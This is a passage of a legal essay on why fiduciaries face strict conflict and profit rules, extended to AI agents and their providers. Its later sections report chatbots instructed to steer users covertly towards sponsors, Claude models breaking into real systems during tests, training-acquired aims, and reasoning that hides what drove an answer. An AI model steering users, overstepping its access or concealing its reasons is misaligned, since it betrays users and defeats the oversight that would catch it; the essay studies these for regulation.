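Valsan (2016), in *Fiduciary duties, conflict of interest and proper exercise of judgment*, notes that lawyers now use Voltaire's phrase "to encourage the others" in earnest to defend the strict rules. Lady Justice Arden did so in *Murad*. Voltaire was joking that the English found it useful to kill an admiral from time to time. In 1757 a naval court martial had Admiral John Byng shot for failing to save Minorca from the French, although he had warned his superiors about damaged ships and a shortage of men.

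According to Valsan, Robert Flannigan argued in 2006 that only a "sledge-hammer" would make fiduciaries in general give up hope of gaining by manipulating how a transaction looks. If courts spared every fiduciary who had a good explanation, all fiduciaries would have a reason to prepare one. Gareth Jones had made a narrower claim in 1968, that a court should have discretion to take an honest fiduciary's gain when it considered this necessary to deter others.

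Valsan objects that punishing innocent people is poor deterrence, because it teaches the guilty that appearances matter more than guilt. He adds that everyone has a duty not to steal, so the wish to deter theft cannot explain why fiduciaries face special rules. In *Justifying fiduciary duties*, Miller similarly complains that theories that treat the rules as a means to some social goal tend to overlook the possibility that the nature of the liability itself justifies the rules.

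The comparison with Byng is unfair to Flannigan. An honest fiduciary can usually avoid liability by asking permission, whereas Byng could not have avoided execution that way, and a fiduciary who is held liable loses only his gain. A blunt rule is also easier to know about in advance. Hicks accepts that fiduciaries can be expected to understand that they must give up a disloyal gain, though probably not the finer points of the rule. That favours Flannigan's rule over Jones's, because under Jones's rule a fiduciary cannot know whether the court will make an example of him.

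### Fiduciaries who deceive themselves

Eldon worried about trustees who lie to the court, but a trustee may first have misled himself. In *Wormley v Wormley* (1823), Justice Johnson of the US Supreme Court wrote that when a trustee mixes his own affairs with the trust's, the party "most likely to be imposed upon is the actor himself, if honest". He added that a dishonest trustee could usually defeat any legal investigation.

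Samet (2008) defends the strict rules by pointing to the risk of self-deception. A principal who knows much less than her fiduciary depends heavily on his conscience. If he persuades himself that a deal will not harm her, his conscience no longer protects her. Wide discretion makes self-deception easier, because he has to decide for himself what his duty requires, and his power over her increases the temptation. Samet concludes that a fiduciary should never consider whether a particular conflict is acceptable.

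Mr Poole can answer honestly whether the house belongs to the trust, and he needs no other answer to apply the self-dealing rule. He is much less reliable in judging whether the grandson would be better off if Poole bought it. The general no-conflict rule is less clear-cut because, under Lord Upjohn's test, Boardman had to ask himself whether there was a "real sensible possibility" of conflict, and a man who hopes to buy shares can easily persuade himself that there is none. Samet's argument therefore supports the self-dealing rule better than it supports a no-conflict rule with that threshold.

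### Judgment that nobody can measure

Valsan's own theory is broader because it also covers a fiduciary who may be biased without having rationalized his conduct. He adopts the philosopher Michael Davis's definition, under which a person has a conflict of interest if someone relies on him to exercise judgment on their behalf and he has an interest that tends to interfere with that judgment. Davis gives the example of refereeing his own son's football match. He might be too lenient, or too harsh in trying to be fair, and he would not know which.

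Judgment here means choosing without a formula. A critic needs it to say how good a play is, but a bank president does not need it to decide whether to embezzle. Poole needed it to decide when to sell the house and at what price. Honest and capable trustees might have made different decisions without any of them being wrong, so there is no correct decision to compare his with. Valsan concludes that nobody can measure how much Poole's wish for the house affected his decision.

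Valsan draws on psychological research suggesting that self-interest works automatically, while following a professional duty takes conscious effort. Trying harder may not help, because some studies find that people underestimate their own bias and others find that they correct too much for it, although his source for overcorrection is an undergraduate thesis. The size of the effect on real trustees is uncertain.

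The idea dates back at least to the eighteenth century, when the Scottish judge Lord Kames compared the ban on trustees' purchases to a ban on judges buying land that was the subject of a lawsuit. In *Re Skeats's Settlement* (1889), people who had the power to appoint "any other person" as trustee appointed themselves. Mr Justice Kay held the appointment invalid without needing to suspect them of wanting money, because nobody could avoid "some bias one way or the other" about his own fitness.

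Valsan can explain, without treating an honest trustee as a suspect, why honesty is no defence. He also has a good answer to Langbein, since better records cannot reveal an influence that the trustee himself never noticed. But his theory makes the defence of informed consent harder to justify. He cites research in which disclosing a conflict made advisers feel free to follow their own interests, and sometimes made the people they advised trust them more. If fiduciaries and principals behave the same way, courts accept consent too readily. Consent is easier to defend when the principal takes over the decision, as the grandson does when he chooses whether to sell Poole his rights, than when the fiduciary goes on advising.

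Another difficulty is that taking Poole's £60,000 does not undo the effect of bias on a sale two years earlier. The remedy could reduce bias beforehand, because a trustee who knows he can't keep a profit has less to gain. But then it works by deterrence after all, and only if he expects someone to find out.

### A profit that belongs to the principal

Lionel Smith once argued that a fiduciary must act from a particular motive, and that courts need strict rules because other people's motives "are inscrutable at the best of times". This is close to Eldon's reasoning. Smith later explained the no-conflict rule as protecting the fiduciary's judgment, as Valsan does, but he explained the no-profit rule differently. He argued that the law treats what a fiduciary gains from the role as the principal's from the start, much as the money a cashier takes from customers belongs to the shop. The shop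 owner does not have to prove, to claim it, that the cashier was dishonest or that another cashier would have sold as much.

Smith's *The Law of Loyalty* (2024) appeared in time to influence the judgments in *Rukhadze*, and Wilde has examined its effect on them. Lord Briggs, for the majority of the UK Supreme Court, likewise derived the duty to hand over profits from the fiduciary's undertaking of loyalty. Smith's *Prescriptive Fiduciary Duties* rejects the prevailing Australian view that fiduciary duties only forbid conduct. The duty to hand over profits fits Smith's position better than the Australian view because it requires a fiduciary to act.

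If the profit belongs to the principal, that explains why the fiduciary's honesty, the absence of loss and what would otherwise have happened are all irrelevant, and why a court takes the profit once and not three times over. But everyone agrees that a cashier's takings belong to the shop, whereas people disagree about whether Webb's £500,000 should belong to her company. Saying that it does because she was a director comes close to restating the rule. This theory also cannot explain why the grandson may undo Poole's purchase before Poole has made any profit, for which Smith needs his argument about judgment.

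### Loyalty as a way of deliberating

*Intentions, Compliance, and Fiduciary Obligations* (Galoob and Leib 2014) argues that loyalty, unlike promise-keeping, cannot be achieved by accident. In one example, Abner has promised to give Barry five dollars on Tuesday. On Tuesday, thinking it is Wednesday, he gives Barry a five-dollar bill that he mistakes for a one. He has kept his promise. In another, Tammy, a trustee, knows that one of three options is much better for her beneficiary than the others, but she chooses by throwing a dart, which happens to land on the best one. She has done what a loyal trustee would do, but she has not been loyal.

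On their account, the fiduciary must take the principal's interests into account when deliberating, must do so because they are the principal's and not for some further reason, and must be ready to reconsider if those interests change. Outward compliance could never prove all this, since Tammy's conduct would look the same if she had chosen the option on its merits.

Galoob and Leib's later article, *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out* (2018), uses a real case, *Item Software v Fassihi*, in which a sales director urged his managing director to bargain hard with the company's main supplier. This may have been good advice, and a loyal director might have given it too, but the sales director was secretly proposing to take over the supplier's business himself and urging the supplier to end the contract.

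Courts can sometimes find evidence of how people deliberated. In the *Nine Systems* case in Delaware, a board approved a refinancing that cut some shareholders' stake from 26% to 2%. The court found the price fair but held that the directors had breached their duties because the process was unfair. They valued the company in handwritten scribbles and held meetings on the Sabbath and Jewish holidays, when they knew the only independent director could not attend. Galoob and Leib treat the case as a breach without any conflict or direct profit, which is doubtful because the refinancing increased the controlling shareholders' stake.

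If loyalty is partly a state of mind, it is puzzling that the law also condemns fiduciaries who deliberated loyally. Galoob and Leib reply that the rules mainly concern behaviour because courts are badly equipped to assess complex mental states after the event. They take this reason for strict liability from Lord Eldon, not from their own theory of what loyalty is. The fiduciary's state of mind still affects how serious the breach is. In American bankruptcy law, for example, some debts arising from a fiduciary's breach survive bankruptcy only if he knew that his conduct was improper or was grossly reckless about it.

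### Four test cases

The theories are easier to compare on facts that a real court would seldom meet. The table uses four cases and shows whether each theory gives a reason to apply the strict rules. In the first, an honest fiduciary has made an unauthorised profit and the court knows everything, including his motives and what would otherwise have happened. In the second, an agent wants nothing for itself or for anyone else. In the third, an agent has an interest that affects its decisions without its knowledge. In the fourth, a fiduciary makes a profit that the principal could never have made. An asterisk marks an answer inferred from the theory. The other answers come from the theory's author or from a published account of the author's view.

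| Reason for the rules | Honest fiduciary, all-knowing court | Agent with no interests | Agent biased without knowing it | Profit the principal could never have made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden facts | No* | No, unless an interest may be hidden* | Yes* | Only if the impossibility is hard to prove* |
| Protecting other duties | Yes, because he ran the risk* | No* | Yes* | Yes |
| Deterrence | Only to make others ask first* | No* | Only to keep people out of conflicts* | Yes* |
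| Self-deception | Yes, so that others do not start weighing their own conflicts* | No* | Yes, if it has deceived itself | Yes* |
| Protecting judgment | No, if the court can measure the bias* | No* | Yes | Yes |
| The profit is the principal's | Yes* | Yes, for any profit it receives* | Yes, but the bias is irrelevant* | Yes* |
| Loyal deliberation | No, if the court can see that he deliberated loyally* | No, but it may still be disloyal | Yes | Yes, while courts cannot see how he deliberated* |

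Valsan thinks a decision made under a conflict is flawed even if the fiduciary tries to put the interest aside, because nobody can measure the interest's effect. He would therefore object to the hypothetical of an all-knowing court. But that court could see what the fiduciary would have decided without the interest, so it would know whether the interest had changed the decision.

Under most of the theories, the strict rules serve no purpose for an agent with no interests. Such an agent might still be careless, or choose at random like Tammy, who broke neither the no-conflict rule nor the no-profit rule. Galoob and Leib imagine a hedge fund that charges its investors high fees and makes them money, while its software picks trades at random. They think the investors might recover the fees for disloyalty, but a principal could also complain that such an agent had not used the care or judgment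 she was paying for. The principal may also be unable to tell whether an agent really has no interests.

### How the theories fit the decided cases

Eldon's decisions in *Lacey* and *James* fit the argument from hidden facts best, as does Section 16(b), whose drafters thought intention impossible to prove. *Bennett* fits it less well because, as Valsan points out, Eldon also blamed "human infirmity" there, meaning that a trustee could not keep a personal interest from affecting how he did his duty. *Aberdeen Railway* fits both Conaglen's and Valsan's accounts, because Blaikie had to use his judgment when bargaining with his own firm.

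Valsan's theory fits two other English cases well. In *Guinness*, Lord Templeman and Lord Goff worried about the impartiality of directors with a stake in the outcome. In *Holder*, Victor, who kept the farms, had exercised no judgment for the estate in arranging the sale, so his wish to buy could not have distorted any.

*Regal* mainly fits Smith's account, since Lord Russell based liability on the mere fact of a profit, although Lord Wright added the argument about proof. In *Boardman*, the judges who applied only the no-profit rule were also closer to Smith, while Lord Cohen worried about whether Boardman could give unprejudiced advice. The majority in *Murad* relied on both deterrence and the problem of hidden facts, and Lord Briggs in *Rukhadze* on deterrence and the duty to hand over the profit. The judgment in *Keech* is so short that it fits almost any of the theories.

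The argument from hidden facts cannot explain all these decisions alone. It must be combined with a reason to think that something may have gone wrong, which could be temptation, self-deception or unnoticed bias. Nor does it justify stripping a fiduciary of a profit when the court has reliable evidence that he was loyal and the principal lost nothing. But most of the rival justifications also depend on hidden facts. Flannigan supports a blunt rule because courts cannot reliably identify guilty fiduciaries. In Samet's account, the principal relies on her fiduciary's conscience because she cannot check his conduct, and in Valsan's, bias matters so much because no one can measure it. Conaglen's justification depends on hidden facts less, and Smith's explanation of the no-profit rule does not depend on them.

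A judge who lets the grandson undo Poole's purchase at a fair price can therefore rely on hidden facts together with temptation or bias. But if Webb proved that her company could never have repaired the bridges, a judge who still made her give up the £500,000 would need a different reason. The judge could hold that the profit belonged to the company from the start, or that directors need an incentive to ask before they bid.

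## Conflicts of interest in the companies behind AI agents

Anyone who read Nora Webb's bridge contract could see her conflict of interest, because her own firm had signed it. The company behind an AI agent can have an equally well-documented conflict. An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that carries out tasks such as finding and booking a hotel for a user with little supervision. The user wants the best hotel for the money, but the company may earn more if the agent books a different one.

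### The offer the user never sees

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to buy something for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. The user has paid less than her limit and has no reason to suspect that a cheaper offer existed. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai note that a company can build in such a preference through the system prompt, which contains instructions that the model receives before the user's request and that the user normally cannot see.

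An AI agent's provider may earn commissions on sales or advertising fees from sellers, or may sell goods of its own. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) discusses Amazon's "Buy for Me", an agent introduced in April 2025 that buys from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon made it part of "Alexa for Shopping", which draws on a user's whole shopping history. Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives, or whether profit margins and advertising deals affect its recommendations. This is evidence that Amazon has an incentive to steer shoppers, but it does not show that Amazon does so.

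A shopper looking at ten search results can give less weight to the one marked "sponsored". Liu (2026) points out in *TourMart* that when a travel agent built on a language model reduces those ten results to a sentence of advice, the label "has nowhere to attach". Mr Poole's grandson could find the sale of the house in the land register, but any record of the hotels that an AI agent passed over is likely to be on the provider's computers.

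### Experiments on sponsored recommendations

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on DeepSeek v3.2, Qwen3 235b, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5.

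| How the sponsored books were promoted | Participants warned | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher in search results | No | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, described neutrally | No | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | No | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with "Sponsored" labels | Yes | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | No | 40.7% | 9.5% |

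The detection score averages, across participants, the share of the books each person named as promoted that really were promoted, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero. Putting sponsored books first did not significantly change how often people chose them compared with the search page, but telling the model to persuade nearly tripled that rate. The warning and labels reduced the rate by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Models told to hide their purpose persuaded fewer people, but their promotion was harder to detect. The five models did not differ significantly.

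The experiment does not show that participants ended up with worse books, because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random and these were, on average, as good as the others. When participants could swap their book for $1, those whom a chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as anyone else. Once they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) similarly warns that in other experiments on sponsorship, a model's choice of product does not measure what a person would gain or lose from it.

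*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) shows the potential for harm more clearly. It tested two OpenAI models and ten open-source ones after nudging them towards a sponsor. When the user was in financial distress, the OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the open-source models did so in 958 of 1,000. When a user asked to book with one airline, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, mentioned the sponsor's flight in 79 of 100 trials. Newer GPT models tended to refuse irrelevant advertising but still promoted the lender.

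The simple defence in the paper's title is to ask for a table. A short request for one defeated the sponsored recommendations in all twelve models. This helps a user who wants to compare the options herself, but not one who has told the agent to book. A provider could also instruct its agent to leave the cheaper offers out of the table.

The researchers wrote the instructions in all these experiments, so the results show what a provider could do. Liu thinks nobody can yet measure how much any particular travel agent on the market steers its customers, and proposes a method. A simulated traveller considers the same holiday twice, once after reading a message from an agent that knows the commissions and once after reading a plain description. In 143 such comparisons, the agent's message raised acceptances by 7.7 percentage points when one model played the traveller and by 3.5 points when another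 did. The second result could have been chance, but a longer run of 270 comparisons gave a significant increase of 3.0 points. Liu chose cases in which the traveller was close to undecided, so the effect on ordinary customers would probably be smaller, and nobody has checked whether real travellers respond the same way.

The method matters more than these figures. A judge cannot find out what Mr Poole would have done if he had not wanted the house he was selling, but an auditor can rerun an AI agent with the commissions removed and see what it does. The auditor needs the company to hand over the agent's instructions and a record of the offers available at the time.

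### The Stanford proposal

In an August 2026 brief for Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to impose fiduciary duties on both the developers who train the underlying model and the deployers who offer the agent to users. A duty on the software itself would be unenforceable, because software is not a legal person and has no assets. They doubt that courts would impose these duties on companies under existing agency law, which requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly, so they ask Congress to legislate, starting with fields such as health care and finance.

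A company would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees. It could not steer users towards its own products or partners in ways that "materially undermine the user's interests". It could use users' data only to carry out their instructions, unless they gave informed consent to other uses. It would also need their approval before the agent took certain high-stakes actions.

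Genasci Smith and colleagues are strict about data, comparing the company to a lawyer who breaches the duty of loyalty by trading shares on a client's information, even if the client suffers no harm. They are more lenient about steering, although they think disclosure alone is inadequate because users may never see the options the agent rejected. A company that disclosed its commissions could keep earning them as long as the harm to users was not material. To apply that test, a court would have to learn about the $425 offer and decide how much it mattered.

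### The AI AGENT Act

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Warner's office released as a discussion draft in June 2026, covers software agents that users authorise to act for them on online platforms with more than 50 million American customers. The draft calls this software a "custodial user agent" and forbids it to manage a user's affairs in any way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". It also forbids conduct that would foreseeably harm users or go against their directions or reasonable expectations. The agent may not sell users' data or use it for advertising or profiling.

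Users cannot waive these duties by contract or by "any form of user consent". The draft is stricter on consent than equity, which would let Poole keep his profit if his grandson gave informed consent. But it is much more lenient on profit. Equity's no-profit rule applies whether or not the principal has lost anything, while the draft lets a provider take a commission without asking, as long as the user is no worse off and could reasonably have expected it.

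The wording also leaves a gap, because a commission benefits the provider rather than the software, and the draft defines the two separately. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which would enforce the Act, could argue that the user did not expect the agent to favour paying sellers. The provider must also take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and the draft holds it responsible for a pattern of violations. Still, expressly forbidding benefits to the provider would be simpler.

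The agent must keep records of "actions taken" and show them to users who ask. A record of the $450 purchase would satisfy that requirement even if it omitted the $425 offer, which a user would need to know about to prove detriment.

Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026. The U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* lists no other sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Commerce Committee. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the introduced bill keeps the duties that users cannot waive, including a duty to avoid self-dealing. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley promoted a different bill. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes that bill as making technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents, so it would not help someone whose agent booked the wrong hotel.

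The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive practices, and its endorsement guidelines call for disclosing connections that might affect a recommendation's credibility. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that the FTC's AI cases have mostly concerned exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims for its "AI lawyer", and that nobody knows whether the agency would treat steering by an AI agent as unfair. *The Fiduciary Frame* (Nair, 2026) reports that the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy in July 2026 and took comments until 18 September. Accuracy is a separate problem from steering, because an agent can describe a hotel correctly and still have chosen it for the commission.

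Two other proposals rely more on disclosure. Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that companies should disclose a conflict, eliminate it or treat it as a reason to refuse to answer. For example, a platform funded by payday lenders would have to disclose that funding when a user asked about small-business loans. Greenwood (2026) suggests in *Loyal Agent Evals* that providers promise specific conduct by contract, such as never letting a seller's payment influence a recommendation without disclosing it.

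| Proposal or law | Bans the conflicting interest | Requires disclosure | Judges conduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford brief | No, though other uses of data need informed consent | Yes, of relationships that could influence the agent | Yes, if steering materially undermines the user's interests |
| AI AGENT Act, June draft | Only the use of user data for advertising and similar purposes | Only records of actions, on request | Yes, by harm to users and their reasonable expectations |
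| Erickson's standard | Only if the company does not disclose it or refuse to answer | Yes, as one of three options | Not the main concern |
| Greenwood's contract | No | Yes, if a seller's payment influences a recommendation | Yes, as a breach of contract |
| Existing FTC powers | No | Yes, for endorsements | Yes, if unfair or deceptive |

In a July booklet, Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) said that agents with access to people's email and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". But neither Warner's draft nor the Stanford brief adopts the strict rule that *Regal* applied to company directors. Under both, someone would usually have to find out whether the user had been harmed, and the answer may depend on offers that only the provider can see.

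### Applying the strict rules to a provider

Suppose a statute made the provider in Riedl and Desai's example a fiduciary and applied the no-conflict and no-profit rules in full. Suppose too that the $450 seller pays the provider a $20 commission and the $425 seller pays nothing.

The court would start with the contract between the provider and the seller, which shows that the provider earned more from the more expensive sale. The court would not need to know why the model chose that offer or whether the system prompt mentioned the commission. If the provider argued that the user had consented, it would have to prove that it told her all the material facts. The provider's accounts would show the $20, and the provider, unlike the software, has money to pay.

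If the user claimed compensation instead, she could get $25, the difference between the two prices, but she would have to prove that the cheaper offer existed. The strict rule gives her only $20 but requires much less evidence, since she has to prove only the purchase and the commission.

A company's commissions are also easier to find than a trustee's private wishes. The seller and the provider both have to record the payments, and several employees probably know about them. The parties can still hide a commission, as the agent did in *FHR*, but a regulator who finds one contract may uncover millions of affected purchases.

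The argument from hidden facts is weaker here in one respect, because an auditor may be able to reconstruct what the agent would have done without the commission. That would take access, expertise and good records, whereas a court can quickly check a contract for a commission. The case for a strict rule against providers therefore depends more on proof being difficult than on its being impossible. The rule would cover only the company's own interests, not aims that a model acquired in training and that appear in no contract.

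### Small sums, standard terms and free services

If the provider earns a $20 commission on each of three million purchases, it makes $60 million, but few users will sue for $20. Genasci Smith and colleagues think private lawsuits would be inadequate for this reason and because users cannot see the breach. A regulator could claim the whole $60 million. Warner's draft would also count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine, which could make the penalty much larger than the commissions.

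The gain from each user is harder to calculate when a seller pays a flat fee. If the seller pays $10 million a year for preferred status and the agent has five million users, an equal division comes to $2 per user, including those who never bought anything from that seller. A regulator could take the fee without dividing it. But if a provider favours its own goods, the gain may include customer data and customers' habit of shopping in its app, and the provider's accounts may not include a value for either.

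Under English law, a company's standard terms could also stop a fiduciary relationship from arising, since *Hopcraft* requires an undertaking of loyalty. In April 2026 Greenwood surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and found that none accepted fiduciary duties. The terms left most of the risk with users through warnings and limits on liability.

If a statute made the provider a fiduciary anyway, the provider might claim that users consented by accepting a clause stating that it "may receive payments from partners". That would be weak evidence of informed consent, because the clause omits who paid, how much, and what else was on offer. Fuller disclosure might not protect users much either, given how little effect the labels had in the e-book experiment.

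Providers can accept these duties. Greenwood notes that companies selling software to law firms often agree to act as the firms' agents in limited ways, because the firms have to protect their clients' confidential communications. Companies that sell shopping agents could make similar promises. When Greenwood gave GPT-4o mini a contract setting out its duties, it passed every test in which a seller's payment might have influenced it, but there were only three.

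The last difficulty is that many services may need advertising. Salvi and colleagues note that language models are expensive to run and that usage has grown faster than revenue, which makes advertising attractive. The full no-conflict rule would forbid an agent that was free to users but took money from sellers, even if its advice was good. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that Warner's duties could push providers towards subscriptions or flat fees. These would remove the provider's interest in any particular sale, but some people could not afford them.

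Legislatures could make an exception, as American states did for banks that invest trust money in mutual funds they are paid to manage. In the e-book experiment, listing sponsored books first had little effect, while telling the model to promote them had a large one. This is only one study of a cheap product, but it suggests that a law could let providers sell clearly marked space on the screen while forbidding them to instruct or train an agent to favour the buyer. An inspector could check the system prompt and training records for such instructions without judging individual recommendations.

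This exception would not work for an agent that buys without showing its user any options. Such an agent has nowhere to display an advertisement, so a seller who pays its provider can only be paying to influence what the agent chooses. This makes the case for banning such payments altogether much stronger for these agents.

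## Whether banning conflicting positions can constrain an AI agent's own aims

A ban on sellers' payments would remove a provider's reason to steer its users, but an AI agent might still pursue something its user did not want. Developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, and the scoring can favour something slightly different from good work, such as sounding successful. Researchers say that a model has an aim, or objective, when it consistently acts to bring about a particular result, whether or not it wants things as people do. An aim that a model acquired in training would not appear in a contract or bank account.

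### Restricting positions instead of examining reasons

Suppose a homeowner tells an AI agent to sell his house, and the agent accepts £400,000. Its written reasoning mentions the failing roof, but nobody can tell whether the roof affected its decision. Lord Eldon dealt with the same problem in trustees by forbidding them to buy trust property, so that courts did not have to ask why they had sold it. A legislature could likewise regulate the positions AI agents occupy, rather than try to establish their motives.

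Extending trust law by analogy suggests three bans. An agent would not be allowed to grade its own work, so someone else would have to judge whether £400,000 was a good price. It would not be allowed to negotiate for both the buyer and the seller, or to control assets such as a cryptocurrency wallet for its own purposes if it also traded the same assets for a user. Human fiduciaries already face similar limits. In *Guinness*, Lord Templeman thought a small committee could not impartially value its own work, and Blaikie could not bargain with his own firm on the railway's behalf.

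An inspector could enforce all three bans by checking which software had access to which accounts and which model did the grading. She would not have to interpret the agent's reasoning or know whether it had an aim of its own, which is an advantage because users cannot tell whether an agent has interests of its own.

### What the human rule relies on

The self-dealing rule works for trustees because of five features of their situation. An AI agent with an aim acquired in training lacks most of them.

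| The rule relies on | Trustee who buys the trust's house | AI agent with an aim acquired in training |
|---|---|---|
| An interest visible from outside | The land register shows the purchase | No outside record shows the aim |
| A position separable from the task | He can sell to someone else and remain trustee | The aim may affect every task |
| A gain that a court can take back | His profit, or the house itself | Often no money, and the agent owns nothing |
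| An agent moved by the prospect of loss | He wants to keep his money | Any penalty falls on the provider |
| Some chance of discovery | A beneficiary may search the register | Logs show actions, but perhaps not aims |

A court can tell from Poole's purchase that he had a conflict and what kind of deal to forbid, but a legislature has neither piece of information about an aim that an AI agent acquired in training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses its Claude models, distinguishes pervasive from context-dependent misalignment. A model is misaligned when its aims or behaviour depart from what its developers intended, and context-dependent misalignment appears only in some settings. If an agent misbehaved only when it traded cryptocurrency, a legislature could ban it from doing so once somebody had noticed. Anthropic acknowledges that context-dependent forms may be harder to find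 and more harmful than it expects. Pervasive misalignment would be present in every position the agent held, so the only effective ban would be on using the agent at all.

Buyer and seller can easily use different agents, but if those agents are copies of one model, they share whatever aims the model acquired in training. A trustee cannot escape the self-dealing rule by buying through a nominee, and a second copy looks more like a nominee than an independent buyer. But a ban that treated copies as one agent would also stop two strangers from dealing with each other just because they subscribed to the same service.

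Grading is harder to separate from the task. An agent that tells the grandson the sale went well has graded its own work, and agents are expected under agency law to keep their principals informed. The agent could report the offers and leave the judgment to someone else, but AI now does too much work for people to check it all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a critic's list of claims, including that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that this was ordinary business. A rule that kept models from working on their own successors would therefore mean giving up a lot of AI work.

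There may also be no gain to take back, for example if the agent sold early because its training had rewarded finishing quickly. Undoing the transaction works better, as it does when a trustee buys trust property. A user could discard a grade that an agent gave itself and ask someone else for one. Undoing the sale of a house to an innocent stranger would be harder, since the stranger has rights too.

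### Why liability may not discipline the agent

Cheong and co-authors argue in *Agents Aren't Agents* that liability cannot discipline AI models directly. People obey fiduciary duties because they care about their reputation, income, property and freedom. In one example, a seller tells an estate agent to describe a house with a crack in it as well maintained. A human agent might refuse because she could lose her licence or the buyer could sue her. An AI agent would write the description unless its safety rules prevented it, and the threat of a penalty would make no difference. *AI Agents and the Law* also notes that financial and criminal penalties discipline human agents but not software.

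Cheong and co-authors also reject the idea that an agent with no self-interest is necessarily loyal. The companies that train, host and adapt a model all give it instructions that may override the user's. Agency law forbids a human agent from serving several principals unless they all consent, but every commercial AI agent does roughly that. Removing the other instructions would not solve the problem, because an agent that obeyed only its user would also obey illegal commands.

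A court can still hold the provider liable, but *Agents Aren't Agents* gives two reasons this may not make the agent safer. Some providers may respond by discarding logs or dividing the system among several companies or countries. Others may try to fix the agent and fail. In the paper's example, an AI agent working for a fictional literary agency defames rival authors while promoting a client's manuscript. The agency pays for monitoring and correction, but nobody understands language models well enough to guarantee that the behaviour will stop.

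This objection is strong against relying on the threat of losing a profit, but weaker against banning positions. Nobody can physically prevent Poole from buying the house through a friend, but a provider can withhold the second account or the wallet from its agent, so the agent doesn't need to be deterred from using them. The provider needs a reason to do this, and a penalty can supply one because the provider has money to lose.

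There is also disagreement about how often AI agents pursue interests of their own. Cheong and co-authors think this happens only in very exceptional cases. If so, the provider's conflicts matter much more than the agent's aims, and a legislature should deal with those conflicts first.

### Searching the records of what an agent did

An AI agent's actions may be easier to discover than a trustee's. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given the models access. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model read, wrote and did. The scan missed some transcripts, and Anthropic did not find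 the fourth incident, from January 2026, until August.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The company found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. It concluded that they had happened because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

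No beneficiary could search a trustee's conversations so thoroughly. But Anthropic did not find the January incident for about seven months, even though it held the transcript, and an outsider could not have searched at all. The company also relied on Claude to review Claude's conduct, which a strict ban on self-grading would forbid. Without a model's help, nobody could have reviewed 9.2 million transcripts in a reasonable time. Another company's model could have done the work, but Anthropic would have had to share confidential records with a competitor or run that model itself.

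### Whether written reasoning reveals what moved an answer

Many models write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Researchers plant hints to test whether these steps mention what influenced the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a note that a Stanford professor favours a different, randomly chosen option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researchers can check whether the reasoning mentions the hint's influence.

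A model's reasoning often does not disclose what influenced its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) recounts an earlier Anthropic study in which reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25% of the time. It also describes researchers who measured activity inside models and found that some settled on an answer early but kept producing reasoning for show. Even when the reasoning mentions the hint, the answer the user sees may omit it.

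Other researchers think such tests exaggerate the problem. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful to the process that produced an answer even if it doesn't mention the hint. A person who hears the professor's opinion might honestly rethink the question and write down only the new argument. Searching for the hint's words can also overstate the hint's influence, because a model may mention a hint that had no effect. The paper's experiments used three fairly small models, so the results may not apply to the most capable ones.

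*Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their counterparts without reasoning training, but the comparison tested only hints that invited the model to agree with someone's opinion. The paper also cites evidence that reasoning can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits key factors.

For a court, written reasoning is therefore much better evidence against an agent than in its favour. If the agent had written that it accepted the spring offer to finish quickly, the grandson could have used that against the provider. If it had mentioned only the roof, he would have learned little about whether anything else had mattered. The 25% figure comes from tests of hints on exam questions, so it does not estimate how often an agent would leave out an aim of its own, but it is low enough that a judge should not treat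 an agent's failure to mention such an aim as proof of loyalty.

### Auditors who look for a hidden aim

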